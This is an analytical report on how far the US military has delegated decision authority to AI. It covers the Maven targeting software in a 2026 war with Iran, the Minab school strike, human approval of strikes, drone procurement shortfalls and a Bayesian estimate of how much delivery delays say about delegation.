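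Bondar and Mande argue in their CSIS brief that Maven was built to give a picture of the enemy, and that it does not plan missions, keep aircraft out of each other's way or direct thousands of drones in real time. Palantir's own documents seem to contradict this, since they list "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" among Maven's basic capabilities. A vendor's list does not prove that a capability is in use, so the safest reading is that Maven helps to plan strikes but does not run a battle.

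### How Maven spread

In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir, worth up to $480 million, for the Maven Smart System, which five major commands were to use first. A year later, when Maven had more than 20,000 users, the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a senior Pentagon official who told a conference that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. The number of users has therefore doubled roughly every seven months since May 2025, slightly slower than the six months Palantir has claimed.

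In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", a permanent programme with its own place in the budget. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every regional command was already using it. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network. That is about 4 per cent of its request for DAWG, so judging the growth of machine authority by spending would mean looking mostly at drones and missing the software closest to operational decisions.

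Software has bottlenecks too. Officials told Harper's conference that the military was short of computers secure enough to train models on classified data. But a battery shortage won't delay a software licence, and the Pentagon can replace the language model inside Maven without changing the number of accounts. It has barred Anthropic from its work since their dispute over contract terms.

Maven's uses are also widening. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that his job was "no longer just the tactical use cases" and that he now wanted to connect supply chains and logistics to prepare for wars lasting months. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* lists force placement, modelling and simulation, and budgeting among the newer uses, which are operational and even strategic subjects. The Marine Corps' announcement, quoted in Vincent's *Marine Corps moves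 to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026), also mentions "strategic, operational, and tactical data". However, a program can hold strategic data without making strategic decisions, and Stanley conceded that the department was not yet good at the logistics work. There is fair evidence that Maven informs people at higher levels, but none that they have handed over decisions to it.

### The strikes on Iran

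The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than 2,000 in the first 96, and about 13,000 in 38 days. Officials say Maven helped US forces reach all three totals.

The first day accounts for about half of the targets in the first four days. The average over the 38 days was about 340 targets a day, in line with the 300 to 500 that Al-Monitor (2026), citing CSIS, reported for the period after the third week. A burst followed by a steady pace suggests that planners had prepared many of the first day's targets before the war. The later pace is probably a better sign of what Maven contributed, because staff then had to find and check new targets during the fighting.

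Nobody has shown publicly how much of the increase was due to Maven. The CSIS explainer calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but gives no baseline. It also relays an anonymous official's claim that image recognition made targeting ten times faster and language models made it another five times faster. These are impressions from people inside the programme. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range.

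Two exercises give somewhat better evidence. In 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a unit that had employed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces Maven's image-recognition models, said in Breaking Defense (2025) that one team had cut the time from detection to attack from hours to minutes during an exercise. Exercises don't reproduce the confusion of a real war or include civilians, so the gain in Iran may have been smaller.

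Even with more targets, leaders still had to decide what the strikes were for. By July the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that his target list was mostly exhausted, although Iran was still fighting. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory", and that the systems do not address whether more strikes bring success. If he is right, people still made the strategic judgment, but made it badly. The software may have influenced that judgment, because a commander with a long list of targets can easily mistake working through it for winning the war.

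### Does a person who approves a target decide on it?

The official position is that software only proposes. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", Cooper wrote in March 2026, in a post quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Defense One also reports that Pentagon policy requires people to select every target.

Critics accept that people approve the strikes but doubt that approval always involves a judgment. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, fears that approval could become "a mere formality" because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests without checking it. Feldstein calls the time operators have to review each case "exceedingly small". RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* is more cautious. It says that machines working at this speed may end up driving human decisions, but that the degree of oversight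 in Iran remains unclear.

No one appears to have published a measurement of how long people took to approve a target in Iran. The closest figure is Army leaders' goal for units to make 1,000 decisions an hour, each choosing or dismissing a target. One person making all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each, which sounds like approval in name only. If 20 people shared the work, each would have 72 seconds per target, which is still very short for deciding whether a building is a barracks or a clinic, though it might be enough for a tank in an open field.

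The pace in Iran doesn't imply reviews that short. If 20 people each worked 12 hours a day, they could review 340 targets a day and spend about 42 minutes of one person's time on each, and Central Command presumably had more than 20 people. Maven's defenders can add that the software mainly saves clerical time. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software does the collecting, a reviewer could think for longer about each target and still finish sooner. The dispute is over whether commanders used the saved time for review or for more strikes, and the number of strikes alone isn't enough to settle it.

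The rate at which people reject the software's proposals would be more informative. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites 2024 Pentagon data showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. The software has probably improved since, and identifying an object is not the same as proposing a target. But if its proposals were anywhere near that accurate, careful reviewers would reject many of them. If they rejected almost none, that would be strong evidence that the software was deciding in practice. The Pentagon has not released a rejection rate.

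Even when people review its output carefully, software influences which decisions they face. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, recounts a case from the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men. A survivor, who lost an arm, said that they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. By the official standard a human made the decision, because a person gave the order, but that decision arose only because Maven had detected the vehicle.

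### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Most published death tolls are between 150 and 200, and most of the dead were children. The building had once been part of a military base. It was fenced off from the base some time between 2013 and 2016, but US intelligence did not reflect the change.

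According to some accounts, the software was not to blame for the school strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, and officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, but according to Bloomberg's later account of it, summarised in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

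These accounts are compatible. Some people failed to update the records, and others may have assumed that software would catch the error. If Bloomberg's sources are right, some staff had in effect delegated a safety check to software whose maker did not accept responsibility for that check, and no contract, senior review or order would have recorded the change. This is the best evidence so far that machines can gain authority through habit. But it rests on unnamed officials describing an unpublished report, and it concerns one strike in 13,000, so it can't show how common the habit was.

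According to the same account, the administration's order for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets. US doctrine includes an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, known as vetting, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone did this before the war. Ordering the assault and leaving vetting optional were both human choices, and they weakened later human approval. Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag what reviewers may have missed. These could prevent another Minab, but they would also shift more of the checking to software.

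Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, thinks people arguing over who decides are overlooking the larger risk. He told O'Connor that it matters more "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", because a military that doesn't study the effects of its strikes can't know whether its tools are helping.

### Should the software count as a weapon?

Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to treat the whole chain, from detecting a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. Directive 3000.09's test for an autonomous weapon concerns the human's role, not the machine's physical form, so they argue that a program that picks targets and orders drones to attack them meets the test as clearly as a drone that picks its own targets. They also point out that the White House memorandum of June 2026 treats AI as a stack of layers and requires that people be able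 to monitor and correct AI systems, not only the munitions those systems direct.

If the Pentagon accepted the argument, headquarters software that could launch attacks by itself would need the senior review that now applies to certain weapons. Those reviews would also leave a record of growth in the software's authority, which counts of drone deliveries don't measure.

Bondar and Mande's proposal wouldn't clearly cover Maven as it works today, because a person orders each strike. By the Directive's logic, Maven resembles a semi-autonomous weapon spread across a headquarters. Software that attacks without such an order is still a forecast. Bondar and Mande also define their proposal's scope in two inconsistent ways. One definition covers agents that can select and attack without intervention. The other covers any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction", which might include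 a program that schedules ammunition trucks.

Updates would make review difficult in practice, because developers change software like Maven all the time and substantial changes trigger a new review. The Pentagon would have to slow the updates or define "substantial" so narrowly that most of them did not need review.

None of this refutes the central point that a definition tied to the munition leaves out where a target may actually be chosen. But it makes the narrower claim, limited to software that can order an attack without a person, much easier to defend.

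### The case that AI still does little

The most direct contrary evidence comes from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. At a Wall Street Journal conference in November 2026, he said that developing targets relies less on AI than on intelligence reports, satellite imagery and other human-led investigation, Hindustan Times reported. "We're not that sophisticated in doing these kinds of things," he said of AI-generated targets.

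Michael is in a position to know, but he was speaking while the school strike remained unresolved, and declined to discuss it, so he had a reason to play down the role of AI. Stanley described the 13,000 targets as "using AI at scale", but his office runs Maven, which gave him a reason to overstate that role. Their statements may refer to different work. Developing a target means establishing what a site is and why it matters, which can take analysts months. Maven may then sort the results, rank them and match them to weapons. If so, Maven processed a list that people had largely written, which would explain why there were many strikes but few targets found by AI. However, the two kinds of work overlap, because Maven's models also search the satellite imagery that Michael counts as human-led work.

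In his Carnegie study, Steckler doubts that commanders will soon lose their power to approve the use of force, which also supports the sceptics. His main case is the drone, though, so his evidence is less relevant to headquarters software. His forecast is also compatible with the critics' worry, since a commander can keep the power to approve but use it less and less carefully.

On balance, AI seems to have moved upward as an adviser. It helps to order and match targets across a campaign, which it did not do when Project Maven only sorted drone video. The evidence that it has gained authority at that level is much weaker and comes mostly from accounts of over-reliance.

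### Nuclear weapons

At the strategic level, the United States reserves the decision for people, and only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop, but a later administration can replace that policy. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not sign a treaty. A month later Congress stated in the defence policy act for fiscal 2025 that AI should not compromise the requirement for people to take positive action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. This provision is law, but it is a statement of policy and not a prohibition with penalties.

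The Senate's pending bill would ban AI launch decisions. NOTUS reports that it would also forbid using AI to plan any military attack without "appropriate levels of human judgment", though the text does not explain in detail what that judgment involves.

No public report describes a machine with authority over nuclear use, so any movement at this level has been towards firmer limits, though secrecy makes that conclusion less certain. The limits are weakest on advice, where Maven has had the most influence. The Senate committee left out a proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting, so software could still rank targets for people to approve. A president warned of incoming missiles might have only minutes to choose among the ranked options, far less time than planners had before the first strikes on Iran.

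## Do the obstacles that delay purchases also slow the granting of authority?

Some of them do. If the Pentagon is short of people to test new weapons, it will be slower both to accept a drone and to let it make decisions. A shortage of batteries would delay delivery of the drone but not the granting of authority.

If the same obstacles slow both buying and delegation, a missed delivery is a reason to expect slow delegation too, even if deliveries themselves have no effect on it. This gives the sceptic a better argument than the claim that authority grows with the number of systems delivered. But it works only if the obstacles that cause shortfalls also make commanders slow to delegate.

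### Eight barriers, sorted by what they delay

Steckler's Carnegie study of August 2026 has the fullest list of obstacles. He drew on his own military service and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian forces, defence companies and universities. He cites roughly ten interviews, most from October 2025. His eight categories often overlap. He judged how hard each obstacle would be to remove but doesn't estimate how many months any of them adds. His study is therefore better evidence that an obstacle exists than of how much it matters.

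Steckler asks what slows the spread of AI in general and doesn't separate buying AI from giving it authority. The two right-hand columns below show that separation, which is inferred from his examples.

| Barrier | Example from the study | Delays buying? | Delays delegation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | US Marines fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes. | Only if the machine is useless without autonomy | Yes |
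| Cultural inertia | In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation centre argued that more drones would take resources from crewed aircraft. | Yes | Yes |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two separate offices managed the Switchblade purchase, one for the aircraft and one for the munition. | Yes | Little |
| Political obstacles | A House subcommittee demanded a line-by-line account of a new AI centre's budget. Human rights groups campaign against "killer robots". | Yes | Yes |
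| Industrial challenges | One manufacturer says that components cost 100 times more when a US firm can't use Chinese ones. | Yes | Little |
| Testing and evaluation | THAAD, a missile-defence system, took 16 years to get from contract to first fielding. | Yes | Yes |
| Integration | A warship captain put off installing an AI update during a period of fighting. | Little | Yes |
| Human oversight | A routine flight by a medium-sized Army drone needs an approved schedule, a risk assessment and a mission brief. | No | Yes |

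The sceptic is right that culture, politics and testing delay both purchases and the granting of authority. Testing is the clearest shared obstacle, because a drone needs test ranges and evaluators before the Pentagon accepts it, and more of both before anyone lets it choose targets. Politics is a weaker case, because the committee that holds up a budget is worried about money while campaigners are worried about machines that kill, and either group could succeed without the other.

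Culture does not always affect buying and delegation in the same way. The Army's habits sustained one drone program long after some crews had stopped relying on the drones. From 2014 the Army paired Apache helicopters with the Shadow, an ageing reconnaissance drone that took longer to launch and couldn't fly in the same weather. Some units began leaving their Shadows behind when they deployed to combat. The Army still kept the project going until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing.

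As with batteries, the industrial barrier in chips has little to do with autonomy. According to Steckler, the United States and its allies dominate the advanced processors that run AI aboard a drone. China is on track to control the market for the cheaper chips that handle flight control and communications. Hand-flown drones need those chips too.

Most of the publicly known causes of Replicator's delay are late money, scarce parts and slow contracts, which mainly hold up buying. A programme can therefore miss its target badly even if the obstacles that slow both buying and the granting of authority are mild. A sceptic would do better to cite the shortage of testers or the reluctance of commanders directly than to infer them from a count of drones.

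### What happens when barriers fall

Ukraine has already removed much of what delays purchases in the United States. Testing and approving an uncrewed system there used to take one to two years and can now take as little as two weeks. One soldier told Steckler that when a system goes bad, "we simply stop using it". Ukrainian factories produce hundreds of thousands of drones a month. If the obstacles to buying drones were also the main obstacles to delegating authority to them, Ukrainian drones should by now have a lot of authority.

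Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and is still recruiting. Steckler finds that drone autonomy "still requires significant pilot involvement" and explains that people still outperform the available systems. This supports the sceptic's conclusion that machines are gaining authority slowly. It also weakens the argument that the same obstacles slow both purchasing and delegation, because in Ukraine delegation stayed slow even after purchasing became fast.

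Steckler claims that a total war against an opponent such as China would lower most of the barriers. He expects political objections to be among the first to fall, paperwork to speed up, and military culture to change once the consequences of old habits became obvious. Testing would accelerate but not disappear, because no commander wants equipment that endangers his own troops. The shortage of non-Chinese parts and the hardest technical problems would last for years. Units would also need time to learn. Ukraine's first F-16 fighters arrived 15 months after the United States agreed to send them, and its pilots needed several more months to use them consistently.

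Even then, he doesn't expect autonomous weapons to take over. He thinks the demand for reliable weapons would push the military towards buying cheap, less capable drones in bulk, and that piloted drones would vastly outnumber the rest. He thinks SkyFoundry, an Army project that aims to obtain millions of drones within two to three years, might produce the same split, with many cheap drones steered by people and far fewer large autonomous ones. If he is right, the number of drones could rise enormously without most of them gaining much authority.

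The LUCAS attack drone, used in the war with Iran, is a small example of how fast purchasing can become. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for the drone, which it reverse-engineered from the Iranian Shahed. LUCAS was flying in combat less than a year later. Steckler credits this success to a small, specialised firm and a cheap design, not to any new decision the drone could make.

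He bases his forecast about total war on historical comparisons, such as the War Production Board that Washington set up within weeks of Pearl Harbor, so it is plausible but untested for AI. He also allows that in a war much larger and faster than any so far, with few soldiers near the fighting, leaders might give up their power to approve each use of force. A slow pace in peacetime would then be a poor guide to the pace in wartime.

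### Fewer drones, less trust?

A shortfall might itself slow or speed delegation, apart from any shared obstacles. Most intuitively, it could slow delegation because a unit with few drones tests them less, learns less about them and so may trust them less.

Some arithmetic shows when numbers would matter. Suppose a commander wants to be 95 per cent sure that a drone picks a wrong target in fewer than 1 attack in 100. If it makes no mistakes in n realistic trials, n has to be large enough that

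0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives about 300 trials. For fewer than 1 mistake in 1,000 attacks, the answer is about 3,000. An attack drone destroys itself when it hits, so if every trial were a real attack, a programme with hundreds of drones could meet the easier standard but not the stricter one. Most trials don't have to be real attacks, however. A drone without a warhead can fly over a range many times while the testers record which target it would have chosen. The calculation therefore puts a minimum on trials more than on drones, and a major software change may mean starting again.

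The best anecdote for this link is the warship captain who put off an AI update in 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis in Yemen. The captain was unsure about using the system in combat, which Steckler blames on a lack of doctrine and training. Because the update was ready to install, the case shows that distrust slows delegation, but not that a shortage of systems causes distrust.

The Pentagon's new plans also link trust to experience. Hegseth wants Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to prepare the Autonomous Warfare Command, to test systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in an October letter quoted by MeriTalk that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that competitions, exercises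 and combat will determine which ones the Pentagon buys in quantity. Under this plan, a small number of drones must earn trust before the Pentagon orders many, so a shortfall in the large order would come after most of the trust has formed.

Small trials of this kind are already happening, and they don't need thousands of drones. Military Times' *Recap* (2026) reports that soldiers at Fort Bragg planned routes for small Bumblebee V2 drones, flew them in an exercise on breaching obstacles, and then gave feedback for future designs.

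Past cases give the sceptic little support. Horowitz told Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons such as Phalanx since the early 1980s. They didn't wait for large fleets. Experience doesn't always produce trust, either. The Shadow had flown hundreds of thousands of hours when it moved from infantry brigades to aviation units. A former operator told Steckler that the infantry had considered it a "valued asset", while the aviators saw "just a liability". Trust can also come before experience, and Schneider, summarising the interview, sees the greater danger in generals who trust their dashboards too much.

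Commanders are unlikely to trust a machine nobody has used, so purchasing delays could in principle slow the granting of authority, which would be evidence against upward creep. But there is no public evidence that units trusted Replicator's drones less because hundreds had arrived instead of thousands.

### Do large fleets force people to delegate?

Many expected the opposite when Replicator began. Three months after Hicks's announcement, Bajak (2023) wrote in the Associated Press report *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that the initiative was expected to speed up hard decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough to deploy, including in weapons. Experts believed that faster data processing and communication between machines would inevitably reduce people to supervisors, especially if militaries used lethal drones in swarms, since one person cannot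 steer a hundred drones at once.

If they were right, Replicator's shortfall reduced the pressure to delegate, which gives the sceptic a causal link from missed deliveries to slower delegation.

Bajak also reported little dispute among scientists, industry experts and officials that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within the next few years. Three years later, there is no public confirmation of an offensive one. That doesn't refute the forecast about Replicator, which depended on a large fleet that didn't arrive on time. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, was more cautious about the AI the Pentagon already had. She said that it "augments people" and that none of it was "running around on its own".

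The pressure a fleet creates depends on its size. Steckler thinks that existing training programmes may suffice for a few thousand drones, which the United States has had for decades, but not for hundreds of thousands or millions. By that standard, Replicator's "multiple thousands" would have strained the supply of operators only moderately even if all of them had arrived, so the shortfall can't have relieved much pressure. A shortfall in Drone Dominance, which plans about 340,000 drones, could relieve much more.

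Even there, the number of flights is a better guide to the demand for pilots than the size of the stock, because a one-way drone needs a pilot only once. Ukraine flies about 9,000 drones a day. If those flights were spread evenly over the 50,000 pilots it trained in 2025 alone, each would fly once every five or six days. The real margin is much smaller, since many missions take a whole crew, pilots get killed or injured, and soldiers say a new pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. Still, Ukraine, the heaviest user of drones, has so far met the demand largely by training people.

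The US Army may find that harder. Its three-week course on small attack drones runs only six times a year, and it is unclear whether American schools can produce enough skilled pilots. A shortage of pilots would strengthen the case for autonomy, provided the drones could do the job.

The Pentagon is preparing both solutions. It is creating new career paths for operators, and Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle told the panel covered by Military Times that the Army has a warrant officer specialty in which experts can stay and teach robotics to soldiers. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* reported that the Pentagon also launched a $100 million prize in early 2026 for "voice-controlled, autonomous drone swarming technology". The prize came months after Replicator missed its deadline. Planners evidently respond to the fleet they expect to have, so a late delivery relieves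 less pressure than expected.

Some critics of autonomous weapons also believe that buying them leads to giving them authority. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, warns that as procurement commitments deepen, it becomes harder to ensure afterwards that humans can keep pace with the fighting. On this view, a delay gives governments time to write rules before they depend on the weapons. The Army kept the unpopular Shadow drone in its aviation force for a decade, which suggests that the military holds on to what it has bought, though keeping a drone is different from being unable to restore human control.

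This link helps the sceptic most, because it gives a reason why fewer drones should mean less delegation. It probably matters more for Drone Dominance than for Replicator, which the argument from shortfalls has mostly relied on.

### Do missed deliveries lead to looser rules?

A critic can argue that shortfalls speed up delegation, because leaders tired of waiting cut the tests and reviews that slow purchases, and machines then get more authority with less scrutiny.

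There is good evidence that shortfalls prompt reform. Steckler writes that failures like Replicator's have increased support for it in both Congress and the administration. The Pentagon has since abolished its slow formal process for defining what the military needs, and has put single officials in charge of whole groups of weapons. Hegseth justified the Autonomous Warfare Command by arguing that war was changing faster "than the process to support it". These reforms change who buys weapons and how quickly, but they don't change who approves an attack. Steckler worries that the hurry could lead officials to skip steps such as checking a product's technical data before buying it.

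The largest cut to testing came too early to be a response to Replicator's miss. In May 2025 a Pentagon memorandum reduced the staff of the operational testing office by nearly 74 per cent and its budget by 80 per cent. Replicator's deadline was still three months away. Impatience with slow purchasing in general may have contributed, but that impatience is decades old. (The two-thirds budget cut that Liang reported may overlap with this one, so adding the two would be a mistake.)

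Less testing also may not lead to more delegation. Two former directors of Pentagon testing warned that the cuts could leave troops with "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most". Steckler argues that equipment fielded before it is ready either goes unused or endangers the soldiers who rely on it, as the failure-prone M-16 rifle did in Vietnam. The Pentagon might therefore approve more autonomous weapons while commanders become less willing to turn on the autonomous mode.

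Some testing may also move closer to the people who want the weapons. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* identifies a joint task force for autonomous warfare as the body for operational testing, training and deployment. The Senate committee's proposed robotics command would have its own authority over such tests. Operators know battlefield conditions best, but a body that must deploy a weapon has more reason to pass it than an independent office does.

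On 14 October 2026, Hegseth told a panel at the Army association's meeting, "I want you to tell me which rules can be signed away." He more likely meant purchasing and testing rules than Directive 3000.09, so the remark is probably not the missing evidence. Military Times reported that he was talking about bureaucratic barriers to new technology and wanted officials to identify rules and directives that the department could change without legislation. He named none. Directive 3000.09 fits that description, but Trump had already ordered its revision in June, so Hegseth had little need for a panel to identify it. Much of the discussion was also about new companies, production and access to test ranges.

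Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) made a more specific claim in March, that the Pentagon's January AI memo had "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Five months later, Steckler quoted that requirement as still in force and described the Directive as one of the few Biden-era AI policies the administration had not rescinded. Human Rights Watch therefore seems to have been wrong about the formal rule, although the memo's emphasis on speed could still affect how officials apply it. If the Senate committee's bill passed, no defence secretary could remove the review process on their own authority.

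The critic is right that shortfalls have contributed to rules that speed up purchasing, but there is no good evidence yet for the claim that they have also loosened the rules on what a machine may decide.

### When the software arrives after the drone

Units may also receive drones on time but use them with less autonomy than planned because the software isn't ready. Transformer wrote in March 2026 that no weapon of this kind was yet fully autonomous, and that people often stayed involved because of hardware limits "but sometimes just as a software choice". With the Bumblebee, for example, a person still selects the target and the drone does the rest.

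Better software needs data that militaries don't have. Steckler compares drones with Waymo's driverless cars, whose latest dataset covers more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where the cars operate. Nothing similar exists for unfamiliar battlefields. Fixing one fault can also create another. When developers trained autonomous vehicles on crash data, the vehicles swerved so violently that they caused more crashes.

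Computing power is another constraint. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* notes that the most sophisticated models will probably have to run on computers outside the drone, over links that an enemy can jam or exploit. Smaller models can run on board but can do less. According to the paper, today's drones can't consistently carry out missions on complex battlefields without human control.

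The evidence for this link is the strongest of the four, and it supports the sceptic's conclusion that delegation is slow. But it doesn't support the argument from shortfalls, because the software would have been just as limited if every Replicator drone had arrived on time. On this evidence, full delivery would have made the machines look more powerful than they were.

The gap could also close quickly. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells AI guidance modules for $300 per drone, less than a third of the $1,000 that Allen estimated for a recognition chip in 2025. Steckler thinks capable autonomy is probably achievable soon for large aircraft such as the Air Force's uncrewed jets. An army that had already bought piloted drones could then upgrade much of its fleet at once.

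The Army has also begun to set deadlines for autonomous functions. An October order directs it to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires", meaning artillery and missiles, by fiscal 2028, along with autonomous combat vehicles and breaching systems. The Army could meet that date with launchers that drive and reload themselves while soldiers still choose every target.

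## How much should a shortfall change one's estimate?

Learning only that a delivery was late should probably change one's estimate by just a few percentage points. The reason for the delay can matter much more. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows where both conclusions come from and which assumptions would change them.

### An illustrative calculation

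The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival. In that form it is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is under the two hypotheses. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 3 give 3 ÷ 4, or 75 per cent.

Suppose a reader thinks machines are gaining authority over individual engagements either slowly or fast, and gives each a 50 per cent chance, so the odds are 1. A drone programme can end in three ways. It can miss its procurement target because of money or factories, miss it because the autonomy software failed or troops didn't trust it, or deliver in full and on time. The chances in the table are invented to show how the arithmetic works, and nobody has measured the real ones.

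| What the reader learns | Chance if slow | Chance if fast | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "slow" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall, cause unknown | 0.85 | 0.70 | 1.21 | 55% |
| Shortfall from money or factories | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Shortfall from autonomy software or lack of trust | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 71% |
| No shortfall | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 33% |

The top row adds the two kinds of shortfall together. A miss is somewhat more likely if authority is advancing slowly, so the estimate rises from 50 to 55 per cent. If the reader then learns that a late budget caused the miss, the estimate returns to 50 per cent, because late budgets are equally likely under both hypotheses. If the reader learns instead that the drones couldn't recognise targets, the estimate rises to 71 per cent.

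How much a shortfall should change one's estimate therefore depends mostly on its cause. The 55 per cent is an average over the possible causes. Given these inputs, a shortfall has about a 77 per cent chance of coming from problems with money or factories and a 23 per cent chance of coming from problems with software or trust. Replicator's shortfall had causes of both kinds, though most of those that delayed deliveries had little to do with autonomy. A reader who thought the two kinds equally likely to have been decisive would end at 61 per cent.

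The final estimate depends more on the starting estimate than on the shortfall. Someone who gives "slow" an 80 per cent chance ends at 83 per cent after a shortfall of unknown cause, and someone who gives it 20 per cent ends at 23. Two people who disagreed before August 2025 would still disagree almost as much afterwards.

Three independent shortfalls of unknown cause would raise the probability that the sceptic is right from 50 per cent to 64. But US drone programmes depend on the same Congress and many of the same parts suppliers, so one stalled bill or battery shortage can delay them all. The second and third shortfalls therefore add less than the first. If a lack of money is known to have caused all three, the estimate stays at 50 per cent, as it would after one.

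### What the sceptic can change

The weakest input is the assumption that shortfalls caused by money or factories are equally likely under both hypotheses. A sceptic could argue that, if authority were advancing fast, the probability of such a shortfall would be 0.50, that of a shortfall caused by software or trust 0.10, and that of full delivery 0.40. The likelihood ratio for a money-or-factories shortfall is then 0.60 ÷ 0.50 = 1.2, and the probability of "slow" rises to 55 per cent. If the cause of the shortfall is unknown, it rises to 59 per cent.

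To accept this change, one has to believe that a Pentagon eager to let machines decide would also be better at funding them and getting them built. That is plausible up to a point, since the same leaders might push for both and might defend the budget harder if they expected to rely on the machines. The change is also easier to accept if large fleets create pressure to delegate. Of the four causal links between buying and delegation, only this one gives missed deliveries a direct role in slowing delegation.

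But commanders who trust their drones still don't control budgets or battery production. Enthusiasm may well increase the amount requested without increasing the amount funded, which makes the shortfall bigger. This could happen with DAWG's 2027 budget.

A critic of autonomous weapons can adjust the same input in the opposite direction. If shortages push armies to hand more of each attack to software, as low hit rates in Ukraine suggest they might, then a money-or-factories shortfall could be more common where software is gaining authority fast. If the three chances under "fast" are set at 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20, the same shortfall lowers the probability of "slow" to 46 per cent. Public evidence doesn't clearly favour either adjustment, which is a reason to keep the estimate near 50 per cent.

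The sceptic would need a much larger change to make a late budget as informative as failed software. The chance of a shortfall in money or factories would have to be 0.24 if authority were advancing fast, compared with 0.60 if it were advancing slowly. Weapons programmes in general have a record of delay, so such a low figure is hard to defend.

### How often weapons arrive late

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programmes, most of them for ships, crewed aircraft, missiles and satellites. The major programmes take just over 12 years on average to go from their start to a first usable capability. The 43 that had reached that point took 132 months on average, and 17 that hadn't expected to take 149. (The headline of Military Times' *Pentagon’s top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) is wrong, because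 12 years is the whole journey and not the delay.)

The share of programmes that slip is more useful for judging a missed deadline. For the previous edition of GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (June 2025), auditors looked at 30 major programmes that had yet to reach initial capability and found that 24 had pushed back the date since their first full estimate. Five of the six that hadn't slipped had joined the Pentagon's main acquisition route within the past three years, so they had little time to fall behind.

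That 80 per cent probably overstates how often programmes slip, because programmes leave the group once they deliver, so slow ones stay in it longer. On the other hand, official dates can understate delays. The schedule for the Columbia-class submarine shows its initial capability six months late, while the programme estimates that the first boat is at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery. GAO found eight programmes that had postponed tests or production decisions over the past year without officially moving the final date by more than a year. Six more had no current date.

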